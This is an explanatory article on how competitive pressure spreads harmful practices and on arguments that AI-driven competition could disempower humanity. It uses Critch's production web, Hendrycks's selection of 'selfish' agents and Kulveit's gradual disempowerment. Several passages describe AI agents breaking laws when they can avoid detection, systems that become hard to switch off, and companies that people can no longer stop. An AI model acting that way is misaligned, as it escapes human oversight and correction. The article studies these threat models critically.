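# Competitive pressure on firms, harmful practices and existential risk from AI

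## How competition can push a firm into practices its owners dislike

Competitive pressure is the threat of losing profit or customers, or of going out of business, that a firm faces if it does not match what its rivals do. It usually benefits the public, because it pushes firms to cut waste and lower their prices. But a firm can also cut its costs in ways that harm other people, and its rivals may then have to do the same, even if their owners dislike the practice. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI systems would make this pressure so strong and widespread that people could lose control of their future, or have no future at all. The mechanism is much older than AI, and farming offers a simple example.

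A grower might be able to protect a crop with a less dangerous pesticide that costs more. If the grower uses it, buyers turn to a cheaper seller who uses the dangerous one, and the sacrifice helps nobody. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart use an example of this kind in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects of advanced AI.

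Suppose a unit of the crop costs 100 to produce with the safer pesticide and 95 with the dangerous one, and sells for 103. While every grower uses the safer product, each earns 3 a unit. The first to switch earns 8 a unit because the price has not yet moved. As others switch, they undercut one another to win buyers, and the price settles at 98. A grower who still uses the safer product now loses 2 a unit, while those who switched earn 3, the same as before.

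Buyers now get the whole saving of 5 a unit, while the dangerous pesticide harms field workers, neighbours and wildlife. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a transaction. Society as a whole loses only if the damage exceeds the 5 a unit that buyers save. If the damage is 20 a unit, the switch leaves society 15 a unit worse off, but a grower who refuses to switch still loses money.

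### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model for choices like this one. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

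The general form of the game has four payoffs: the temptation T for a player who defects (here, confesses) while the other cooperates, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the "sucker" payoff S for a player who cooperates while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A single grower, too small to move the price alone, earns the following profits per unit.

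| The grower's choice | Rivals use the safer pesticide (price 103) | Rivals use the dangerous one (price 98) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer pesticide | 3 (R) | −2 (S) |
| Dangerous pesticide | 8 (T) | 3 (P) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the growers count the harm as a loss to themselves. In money alone, R and P are equal, so the growers are no worse off after they all switch than before. Suppose each grower would give up 1 a unit to avoid using the dangerous product. T then falls to 7 and P to 2, and the payoffs run 7 > 3 > 2 > −2. The same order holds for any dislike worth more than 0 and less than 5 a unit. In that range, switching gives a grower a higher payoff whether or not the rivals switch, so the grower doesn't need to predict what they will do. Above 5, the grower refuses to switch even at a loss, and can keep refusing until the money runs out.

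In *Why Farmers Continue to use Pesticides despite Environmental, Health and Sustainability Costs* (2000), Clevo Wilson and Clem Tisdell, economists at the University of Queensland, applied this reasoning to real farms. They argued that the first farmers to adopt pesticides raise supply and lower the market price, so the others must adopt them too, despite their reservations, or lose money. Later the pests develop resistance, the insects that used to eat them die off, and costs rise again. By then, a farmer who gives up pesticides alone faces heavy losses. If all farmers gave them up together, supply would fall, the price would rise and the change would be easier to afford.

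The farmers themselves are among those harmed. Wilson had earlier estimated the yearly cost of pesticide exposure to a farmer in Sri Lanka at between about 12 per cent of a month's income and more than two and a half months' income, depending on the method. Competition only partly explains why farmers use pesticides. Wilson and Tisdell also list ignorance of the long-term effects, advertising by chemical companies and loans tied to the purchase of inputs, and they do not measure how much each of these contributes.

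### Three ways in which the practice spreads

The most direct route is bankruptcy. Owners who refuse the practice lose money until they close or sell, and the firms that remain are the ones that use it. This is a form of selection, in which a practice spreads because those who use it survive or grow faster, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) gives child labour as an example. Where children cost less to employ than adults, even allowing for their lower output, a firm that hires them can cut its prices, and its competitors must then hire children or go out of business. Families can put the same pressure on one another. Parents who send their children to work gain an advantage in the competition for food or status, and other parents follow.

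His second case, bribery, helps to pin down what competition spreads and what it does not. An official who takes a bribe to reduce a firm's tax bill lowers that firm's costs. The firm can then undercut honest rivals, and neither party to the bribe has any reason to report it. An official who demands a bribe for a permit to which the firm is already entitled raises its costs, and the firm has every reason to complain. Competition between firms therefore spreads the tax bribe and not the permit bribe, although people may disapprove of both. (Permit bribes can spread by another path: where senior officials sell government posts, only those who mean to collect bribes can afford to buy one.)

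Many firms are far from bankruptcy and have slack, meaning money they can spend on things other than staying in business, such as better pay or cleaner production. Shleifer describes a slower process for these firms. He treats decent conduct as something owners buy more of when their income is high. When rivals cut their costs, the market price falls, which lowers the owner's income and makes the owner less willing to pay for decent conduct.

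A grower with unusually good land might have costs of 90 a unit with the safer pesticide and 85 with the dangerous one. At the old price of 103, this grower earns 13 a unit with the safer pesticide, out of a possible 18. At the new price of 98, the grower earns 8 out of a possible 13. The farm is still profitable and could keep using the safer pesticide indefinitely. But doing so now means giving up 38 per cent of its possible profit, up from 28 per cent, and some owners who dislike the dangerous pesticide will switch to it.

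The replacement excuse is the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will", and a firm can use it even when it faces neither bankruptcy nor falling income. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studies this excuse in a series of experiments. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) cites Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016, who both argued that if Britain stopped its defence industry from supplying arms, someone else would supply them. The excuse has force when no single seller is pivotal, meaning that the total sold would stay the same if any one of them withdrew. This is roughly true of each grower in the pesticide example, although the total would fall if they all withdrew.

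In laboratory markets run by Ziegler and colleagues, the excuse that someone else would do the harmful act anyway eroded people's conduct more than the influence of the least scrupulous traders did. Bartling and Özdemir found signs that a clear social norm against an act can limit the use of this excuse. More financial slack protects a firm from bankruptcy and makes decent conduct easier to afford, but a rich firm can use the excuse as easily as a poor one.

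### Pressure, greed and who bears the harm

People often blame greed for harmful practices in an industry. Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords in 1863 that "the lust of money" lay behind the treatment of children in the potteries, match factories and lace works, according to Hansard, the British parliamentary record. About 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries, and some carried moulded clay into stoves heated to at least 120 degrees Fahrenheit.

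In 1864 the MP H. A. Bruce proposed extending the Factory Acts, which limited children's hours, to pottery and other trades. Hansard records his summary of a petition from the pottery owners, who deplored that the work stunted children's growth and kept them ignorant. They wrote that manufacturers could not end this by agreement because only some would sign, so they asked the government to look for a remedy.

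Competitive pressure gives an owner a reason to ask for a rule that takes a profitable practice away from everyone, because the rule removes the disadvantage of behaving well, whereas greed alone gives no such reason. The petition fits competitive pressure better than greed, but it is not strong proof. The owners had little to lose by asking, and Bruce told the House that workmen, not the owners, employed many of the boys in the potteries and were generally the harsher masters.

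Greed and pressure can also work together. In the pesticide example, the first grower switches only for the chance to earn 8 instead of 3, but those who follow do so increasingly to protect their earnings. A trade full of scrupulous owners can therefore end up with a practice that nearly all of them dislike, provided a few do not mind it and can expand to serve the market.

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard because others have, until the standard is gone. These races also differ in who suffers. Sometimes the competitors themselves lose, like the farmers whom pesticides make ill. This is a multipolar trap, in which many actors each do what is best for them and all end up worse off. The essayist Scott Alexander calls it "Moloch". In other cases the harm falls on workers or third parties, and the competitors make the same profit as before. The competitors then have only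 a moral reason to seek a way out, and the people with the strongest reason to seek one have no say in how the firms produce.

Shleifer also cautions that people sometimes condemn a practice whose absence would be worse. For example, a poor family with no access to schools or credit may go hungry without a child's wages. So a practice that competition spreads may not do more harm than good, even if people condemn it.

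### When competition does no such damage

The pressure depends on the harmful method being cheaper for the firm, and two things can change that. The first is buyers' behaviour. If enough buyers can tell which growers use the safer pesticide, and will pay at least 5 a unit more for their crop, those growers can sell at 103 while the rest sell at 98. Competition then rewards the safer method. Wilson and Tisdell say such a premium for pesticide-free produce is one of the few ways a single farmer could afford to go back.

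Consumer pressure can discourage a harmful practice only if buyers know about it and care. Shleifer doubts that they usually do. He writes that most people want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them, so a subcontractor that refuses to hire children will go out of business before public opinion changes. He expects protest to work better on a company such as Nike, which earns extra profit from its famous name, than on firms with no extra profit.

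The second is law. A tax of 5 or more on each unit grown with the dangerous pesticide makes the safer one at least as cheap. A ban has a similar effect if it is enforced with large enough penalties. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be at least 20 a unit to cancel a saving of 5. Shleifer expects regulation to fail against cost-cutting practices where the state is weak. Where the state is strong enough, a rule that binds every firm can also push them towards better methods. When employers said that the pottery trade could not do without children, Bruce told Parliament that potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle already used machines for some of the work that children did elsewhere.

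### The argument about AI

In a shorter list of arguments, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the case from competition has two premises, and a conclusion that needs a third:

1. Competition can produce outcomes that none of the parties wants. This can happen because selection favours any behaviour that survives well, or because the best strategy for each well-meaning actor is risky for all, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century.
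2. AI will make the relevant competitions more intense.
3. Competition of that intensity could do harm on an existential scale. (The list leaves this step unstated.)

The conclusion is that AI poses an existential risk through competition, apart from any danger a single AI system might pose. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or will survive but permanently lose most of its chances of a worthwhile future. *Existential Risk* repeats this definition, which excludes any disaster from which people could recover, however many it killed.

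Many shoppers do not compare prices closely at present, which gives firms some slack to treat their workers well. In one example that AI Impacts gives for the second premise, AI tools that compare every product could remove that slack, so that only the firm with the lowest price survives and many workers lose a lot for a small gain to each customer. In another, growers might use AI to find pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace to the company. That would weaken the remedies, since buyers cannot avoid a harm they don't know about, and a government has to know who caused it before it can tax or punish them.

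Few critics deny the first premise, that competition can push firms into practices their owners dislike. Defenders of competition dispute how common such cases are and how long they last, and even Shleifer expects rising incomes to improve conduct in the long run. The second premise is less settled, because AI could weaken some kinds of competition while intensifying others. AI Impacts lists this among its own counterarguments. Supporters of the argument dispute the assumption that buyers and laws could still restrain abuses as they did in the past.

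The argument depends most on the third premise, which so far has the least support. Child labour in the potteries and pesticides on farms did serious harm, but the societies survived, and governments could act once they chose to. For competition to become an existential risk, it would have to cause harm that nobody could undo, for instance by taking away people's ability to intervene.

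## The argument that firms would be forced to hand control to AI

Some researchers think that competition between ordinary firms could cause irreversible harm without anyone intending it. In their account, one firm hands decisions to AI systems to save money, and its rivals follow to avoid losing customers. They call the eventual outcome disempowerment, meaning that people lose the ability to steer the economy, the state and their own lives.

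Handing control to AI is harder to oppose than using a dangerous pesticide, which can harm someone wherever a grower uses it. A firm that lets software place its orders may harm nobody and may serve its customers better. The harm appears only after most firms have done the same, so a customer or regulator could not easily object to any single firm's decision.

### How a firm comes to drop human review

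A wholesaler might use an AI system to choose suppliers, set prices and place orders, with a manager approving each decision. The system works day and night, and the firm can copy it for the cost of the computing power, whereas a new manager needs years of training. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the advantages that will draw investors towards firms run by AI.

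Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects firms to check AI decisions carefully at first and then drop the checks after months or years in which nobody has needed to correct anything. Requiring a manager's approval seems a sensible precaution at first, but it starts to look wasteful if the manager hardly ever finds a mistake.

Suppose a unit costs the wholesaler 100 without the manager's approval and 106 with it, and firms in this trade make 3 per cent profit on their costs. While every firm requires approval, the price is about 109.2 and each firm earns about 3.2 a unit. The first firm to drop approval earns about 9.2 a unit at that price. As others follow and compete for customers, the price falls to 103. A firm that still pays for approval then loses 3 a unit, while its rivals earn 3.

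That firm could still afford some oversight. If the manager approved only half of the decisions, the cost would be 103 and the firm would break even. With a quarter approved, it would earn 1.5 a unit. Competition may therefore reduce human review long before ending it. And if full approval added 2 per cent to costs instead of 6, the firm could keep all of it and still earn 1 a unit. The argument holds only if full review costs more than the profit margin, which will be true in some trades and not in others.

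Review also saves money when it catches mistakes. If the system makes one serious mistake in every 100 units and the manager catches them all, review pays for itself when a mistake would cost the firm at least 600. If a better system makes one in every 10,000, a mistake would have to cost at least 60,000. So the firm has less financial reason to keep the manager as the system improves. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless the law makes the firm pay for it.

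Other organisations then adapt to the faster firms. A supplier that deals mostly with automated buyers might hold a quote open for a few seconds instead of a day. A manager who takes an hour to approve an order would miss the best prices, so human review would cost more than the original 6 per cent. Banks might automate to keep up with the payments, and a government that required slow, detailed reports might lose business to countries that did not.

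Eventually a firm that wanted its human managers back might struggle to find any. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it, even if AI can't do it yet. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that companies that replace workers with AI save money at once, but that when they cut junior posts, they also remove the way people become experts.

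Returning control from AI to humans could be ruinous without being impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it, and adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to this.

### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way a whole economy might reach that point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that can manage staff and recommend business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Together they come to cover materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing,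 and can eventually run without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web.

At first people benefit, because goods are cheap and plentiful and the workers whom the software replaces leave with generous payments. Nobody can make an antitrust case against the companies, because that would require showing that consumers are worse off. Their own board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are endangering human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

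Each AI system in this story keeps raising output in its own industry, as its developers trained it to do, and none rebels or plots against anyone. But the developers trained each system on business results, and its real goals are encoded in numerical settings that nobody can read. As long as a company has to sell to people, it must give them something they want, and any gap between its software's goals and human welfare stays small or hidden. A company that can buy everything it needs from other automated companies and sell to them no longer has that reason to keep people alive and well.

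Critch then changed the details to show that the ending does not depend on them. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate, whereas in the first version the companies bypass them with digital currencies. Regulators in this version demand fuller reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance. Governments that want to shut the web down could do so only through a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

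Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues no matter which people, firms or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. If competition works this way, repairing or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. Critch therefore wants safer systems and also measures that reduce the competitive pressure itself, and he believes the problem can be solved.

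The different versions show that the order in which jobs disappear matters little. But they all assume that automated companies can become self-sufficient, that their software's goals don't include human survival, and that people fail to act in the years when it would still be easy. Critch doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

### Selection among AI systems

Critch says little about why the software would end up with harmful goals. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that selection would favour them. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out, none of which mentions genes. Hendrycks applies them to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own towards a goal:

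1. **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Firms will give their AI agents different goals and limits. A careful firm might tell its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one might tell it not to get caught.
2. **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build new agents out of old ones and imitate their rivals' best designs.
3. **Differences in success.** Some versions spread faster than others. Firms will copy the agents that earn the most and abandon the rest.

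When all three conditions hold, the traits that help an agent spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them. An agent that will break the law when it can escape punishment has more options than one that never will, so Hendrycks expects it to earn more on average.

Even a small advantage can make less scrupulous agents common within a few years if generations are short. Suppose these agents start as 1 in 100 and gain 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others. They would make up half of all agents after about 48 generations, which would take about 48 years at one generation a year but only about four years at one a month. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually be far shorter than a month.

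He calls the traits that win "selfish", meaning that they help an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An agent might spread because it only appears useful, because it gathers money and influence, or because it is hard to remove. If a firm can easily switch off one system but has tied another into its daily operations, the second is more likely to survive. Competition could therefore fill the economy with systems that people cannot easily withdraw.

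Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. With each advance in performance, developers lost some understanding of what they had built. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen.

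That history supports the claim that performance tends to win over transparency, but it offers much less evidence about selfishness. Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and they do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, so selection gave users what they wanted. The outcome would be worse with AI agents only if they could mislead or trap their buyers in ways that browsers could not, or do harm that their buyers do not mind. Hendrycks describes his scenario as speculative and far from certain, and accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent it.

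Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make this argument as part of a wider account of an "AI race". Their section on companies covers the race between developers, then earlier industrial disasters. By their account, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in a collision, calculated that a repair would cost $11 a car, and sold the car without it. Boeing rushed to match its rival Airbus with the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes. At Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, the plant's owner had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. Bhopal resembles the slower process that Shleifer described, in which owners spend less on decent conduct as their income falls.

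These cases show that firms under pressure sometimes cut back on safety, with terrible results, but people could trace the harm to a company afterwards. To explain how competitive pressure could lead to a loss of control, Hendrycks and colleagues add a feedback loop. As AI systems take on more decisions, they deal more with one another, and business speeds up. Managers can no longer follow events, so they hand over more decisions. People also have less reason to learn how anything works, until they can no longer run the economy themselves or judge how well the machines are running it.

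### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters and governments would step in before this happened, because they think people's influence over institutions depends partly on those institutions needing them. People control the economy and the state openly when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also have influence because both need their labour, spending and cooperation. This second kind is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

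In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI did the work instead, the money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

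Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state benefits but account for a shrinking share of spending and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy is growing. The early stages could be misleading, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

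David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, questioned in an interview with Robert Wiblin whether people who own shares in AI companies would keep control whatever happens to wages. He said the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that formal ownership may not preserve influence. But the aristocrats and kings lost ground to other people, so it would take a further argument to show that owners would lose it to their own software.

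The argument about the state is similar. Governments have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to this need. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would depend much less on its citizens' consent. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' taxes less.

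*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops the comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It calls Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. The comparison is better evidence that citizens could lose their political voice than that they would lose their livelihoods.

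Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, in which they include beliefs, values and art. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out with their communities, and this has limited the harm they could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and pass on ideas among themselves. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the point where disempowerment begins, because it supplies the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Its evidence is the effect of recommendation algorithms on politics. Those algorithms influence people, but they still depend on human attention.

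Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped serving people, using the state to correct it could move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. The companies would also have money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

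*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests why governments might not even try. In his scenario, set around 2049, AI systems run procurement, investment and supply chains. Politicians rush from one visible emergency to the next, and the slow decline in people's economic role never becomes urgent. Elections continue, but the winners mostly approve what the software recommends.

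### From scenarios to evidence

Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Sharma, McCain and colleagues on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of early signs of disempowerment in real conversations. The researchers used an automated tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

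Users gave higher approval ratings to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. That matters for the argument about selection, because a company that follows its customers' ratings could make its product worse for them without meaning to. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. In most cases, the study measured potential for harm rather than actual harm. Because it covered individual consumers, it does not show whether firms are giving up human review.

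Sharma and colleagues also revise the expected order of events. They think people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the AI made such a team more productive but distorted its judgement, the team could win business while its work drifted from what its human members valued. A firm could then involve a person in every decision and still lose much of the benefit of human oversight.

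Parts of the wider argument are already well supported. Firms with higher costs than their rivals lose business in competitive markets, and the figures for wages and consumer spending show a real dependence on people. Other premises could be measured, but the writers offer scenarios instead of data. None of them measures how much human review costs in different industries, or how often firms drop it once an AI system seems reliable. Kulveit and colleagues do propose useful measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.

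The argument's boldest premises are conjecture. One is that AI will come to do nearly all work better than people, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. Another premise is that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed them. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people reasonably well today.

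The writers also give different reasons for thinking that people could not reverse the process. Critch imagines that a shutdown would mean civil war, Hendrycks expects the systems that are hardest to switch off to survive, and Kulveit and colleagues think that the economy, culture and the state would each weaken people's control of the other two. Any one of these obstacles could be enough to prevent a reversal if it were strong and lasting, but nobody has yet observed one at the scale of a whole economy.

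## The argument that unlimited competition would wear away what people value

Gradual disempowerment and Critch's production web both begin with firms that hand decisions to software. A more general argument applies to all competitors, whether people, firms, countries or machines. According to this argument, with enough competition and enough time, anything that does not help an actor compete will disappear. Art, leisure and kindness all take time or resources, and an actor who gives them up has more of both to use for winning.

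In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander makes this argument with a story about rats. The first rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation die. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. A group that tries to relieve the crowding by having fewer young does no better, because its neighbours' young take the space.

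Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and cancer. Some competitors discover they can win more food, profit or votes by giving up something else they value. As with the pesticide growers, the rest then have to follow, and nobody stays ahead. They may then give up the next thing they value in the same way, until they have nothing left to give up.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this process value erosion. He argues that competitors under pressure will cut safety if it reduces performance, and that they have the same reason to cut anything else that reduces performance. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up his idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which counts new competitive pressures among the problems that very fast AI progress could bring.

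The rats have no way off the island, no government and no way to grow more food. Most human competitors are less constrained, and Alexander spends much of his essay explaining why people still have art.

### Four restraints, and how technology could weaken them

Alexander's simplest explanation is that people have spare resources. Competitors with more than they need can waste some and survive. He compares the present to the time just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the few animals that find it have more food than they can eat. The surplus lasts until they have multiplied enough to use it up. People multiply slowly, because a child takes nine months to bear and many years to raise. But anyone with enough computers could very quickly copy a program that does a person's work, so programs could use up a surplus much faster than people ever have.

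Physical limits also help, because cruelty becomes unprofitable beyond a certain point, when hungry, exhausted slaves produce less. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom because skilled work is hard to supervise or force. These limits protect people only while owners need human bodies and minds. Drugs that replace sleep and devices that track runaways would weaken them, and robots that need neither food nor rest would remove them.

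A third restraint is the need to please customers and workers. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be struggling to survive against other plantations, but it still has to grow coffee that people will drink and offer terms that pickers will accept. Competition even pushes it to find better ways of doing both. But pickers lose this protection if a machine can do their work more cheaply, and the restraint doesn't protect things that neither drinkers nor pickers care about, such as a rare bird that nests on the land.

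Alexander puts most weight on coordination, meaning an agreement with some way of enforcing it. A government can fine polluters, and students can shun a classmate who cheats. Technology could help by letting people find allies and organise online, but it also lets them trade in ways no government can trace or stop. Enforcement works only when the people who want a rule are stronger than those who break it, and an AI system more powerful than everyone else combined could ignore any rule. A country that restrained its own firms would still have to compete with countries that did not.

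The essay gives examples but no measurements, and it does not estimate how fast any restraint is weakening. Some evidence goes against its argument. People in rich countries have had fewer children as they grew wealthier, unlike the rats, which used every surplus to raise more young. Critics such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also deny that real competition comes close to the kind Alexander describes.

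### What happens to wages when workers can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), had already used a standard model of economic growth to work out how copying would affect pay and population. His machine workers are either ordinary AI or "uploads", which are computer simulations of particular human brains.

In his model, computers raise wages at first. They do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and doing those jobs better makes all the other jobs more valuable. If a haulage firm plans its routes by computer, for example, each driver can make more deliveries. Wages fall only later, when a computer can drive the lorry, because the firm will not pay a driver more than the computer costs.

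That cost has two parts. The owner has money tied up in the machine that could be earning interest elsewhere, and the machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If P is the price of a machine, r the interest rate and d the rate at which prices fall, the cost of using it for a year, and so the highest wage a person can get for the same work, is:

wage = (r + d) × P

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.35. With interest at 10 per cent, a machine that sells for 100,000 then costs its owner about 45,000 a year, leaving aside electricity and repairs. Two years later the machine sells for half as much, and the highest wage is about 22,000. After ten years the highest wage is about 1,400. The wage can fall below the cost of a person's food and rent if a machine costs less to keep than a person does.

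In an ordinary labour market, high pay can last for years because new workers take so long to raise and train. Machine workers can be added without that delay, so owners keep making more as long as each new one earns more than it costs, until their pay only just covers their cost. Hanson calls this result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would keep growing until most people had barely enough to live on.

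Total output meanwhile grows extremely fast. Hanson's model gives the growth rate as:

growth = (a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1 per cent) and h is the growth of the human population (1.5 per cent). The Greek letters measure how much each input contributes to output: α for human labour (0.25), β for ordinary capital such as factories (0.5) and γ for computers (0.02). With these values, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once machines can do all human work, labour's contribution passes to computers, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker halves every two years.

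People do not have to become poor in this model. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, including the machines, their income grows with the economy even when their wages are almost nothing. Wages can also keep rising if the owners of capital want services that only a human can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. In Hanson's later summary, which a colleague restated in *What the Future Holds*, humans may go on living well above subsistence, but machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep going. How bad that would be depends partly on whether the machines have feelings. If most of them were uploads, most of the minds descended from humanity might be poor.

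Later work makes the fall in wages less certain. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and shrink workers' share of income. Wages could still rise or fall, because workers would receive a smaller share of a much larger total. The outcome depends on how important natural resources are, the direction of technical change and returns to scale (how much output rises when all inputs rise together).

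Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that diminishing returns could lower wages, though it calls the argument "not airtight". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human work.) If labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold but output grows only 500-fold, because land and minerals are limited, each worker's pay falls by half unless better technology makes up the difference.

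History gives little support to the idea that population soon catches up with resources. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) points out that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. Farmers were still spreading to new land when the Industrial Revolution changed how people produced things, so the limit that Malthus described was always too far off to matter much. This is a good objection to using human history as proof, but it is weaker against Hanson's model, because machine workers that doubled every ten months would multiply about 4,000-fold in ten years.

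Hanson also mentioned an extrapolation of past economic growth that put a change of this size around 2025, though with large uncertainty. That date has passed, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than such a change would imply.

### How a small disadvantage adds up

The same compound growth makes it expensive to spend money on anything except winning. Suppose two actors start with equal wealth and each earns 10 per cent a year on it. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its earnings on art, leisure and care, so its wealth grows by only 8 per cent a year. After t years, its share of their combined wealth is:

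share = 1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.08)^t)

After 100 years, the actor's share falls from half to about 14 per cent. When earnings are higher, an actor that spends the same fifth loses its position much sooner.

| Yearly earnings | Growth after spending a fifth | Years | Final share of the total | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 100 | 14% | 2,200-fold |
| 45% | 36% | 30 | 13% | 10,000-fold |
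| 100% | 80% | 20 | 11% | 127,000-fold |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because the actor in the first row has lost most of its share but is 2,200 times richer than when it began and can pay for far more art. Other actors have outgrown it, but unlike the artistic rats, it has not died out.

Losing share ruins an actor only if rivals can seize what it needs or bid up the price until it cannot afford it. Suppose both actors need land, which is in fixed supply, and the price of land rises in proportion to their combined wealth. Over the 100 years, the price rises about 8,000-fold. The actor can then buy only 14 per cent of the land, down from half, even though it can afford 2,200 times as many factory goods as before. Its rival is also six times as rich as it is and could spend the difference on weapons. The danger depends on how much of what people need is in fixed supply,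 and on whether property rights hold when one side is much stronger.

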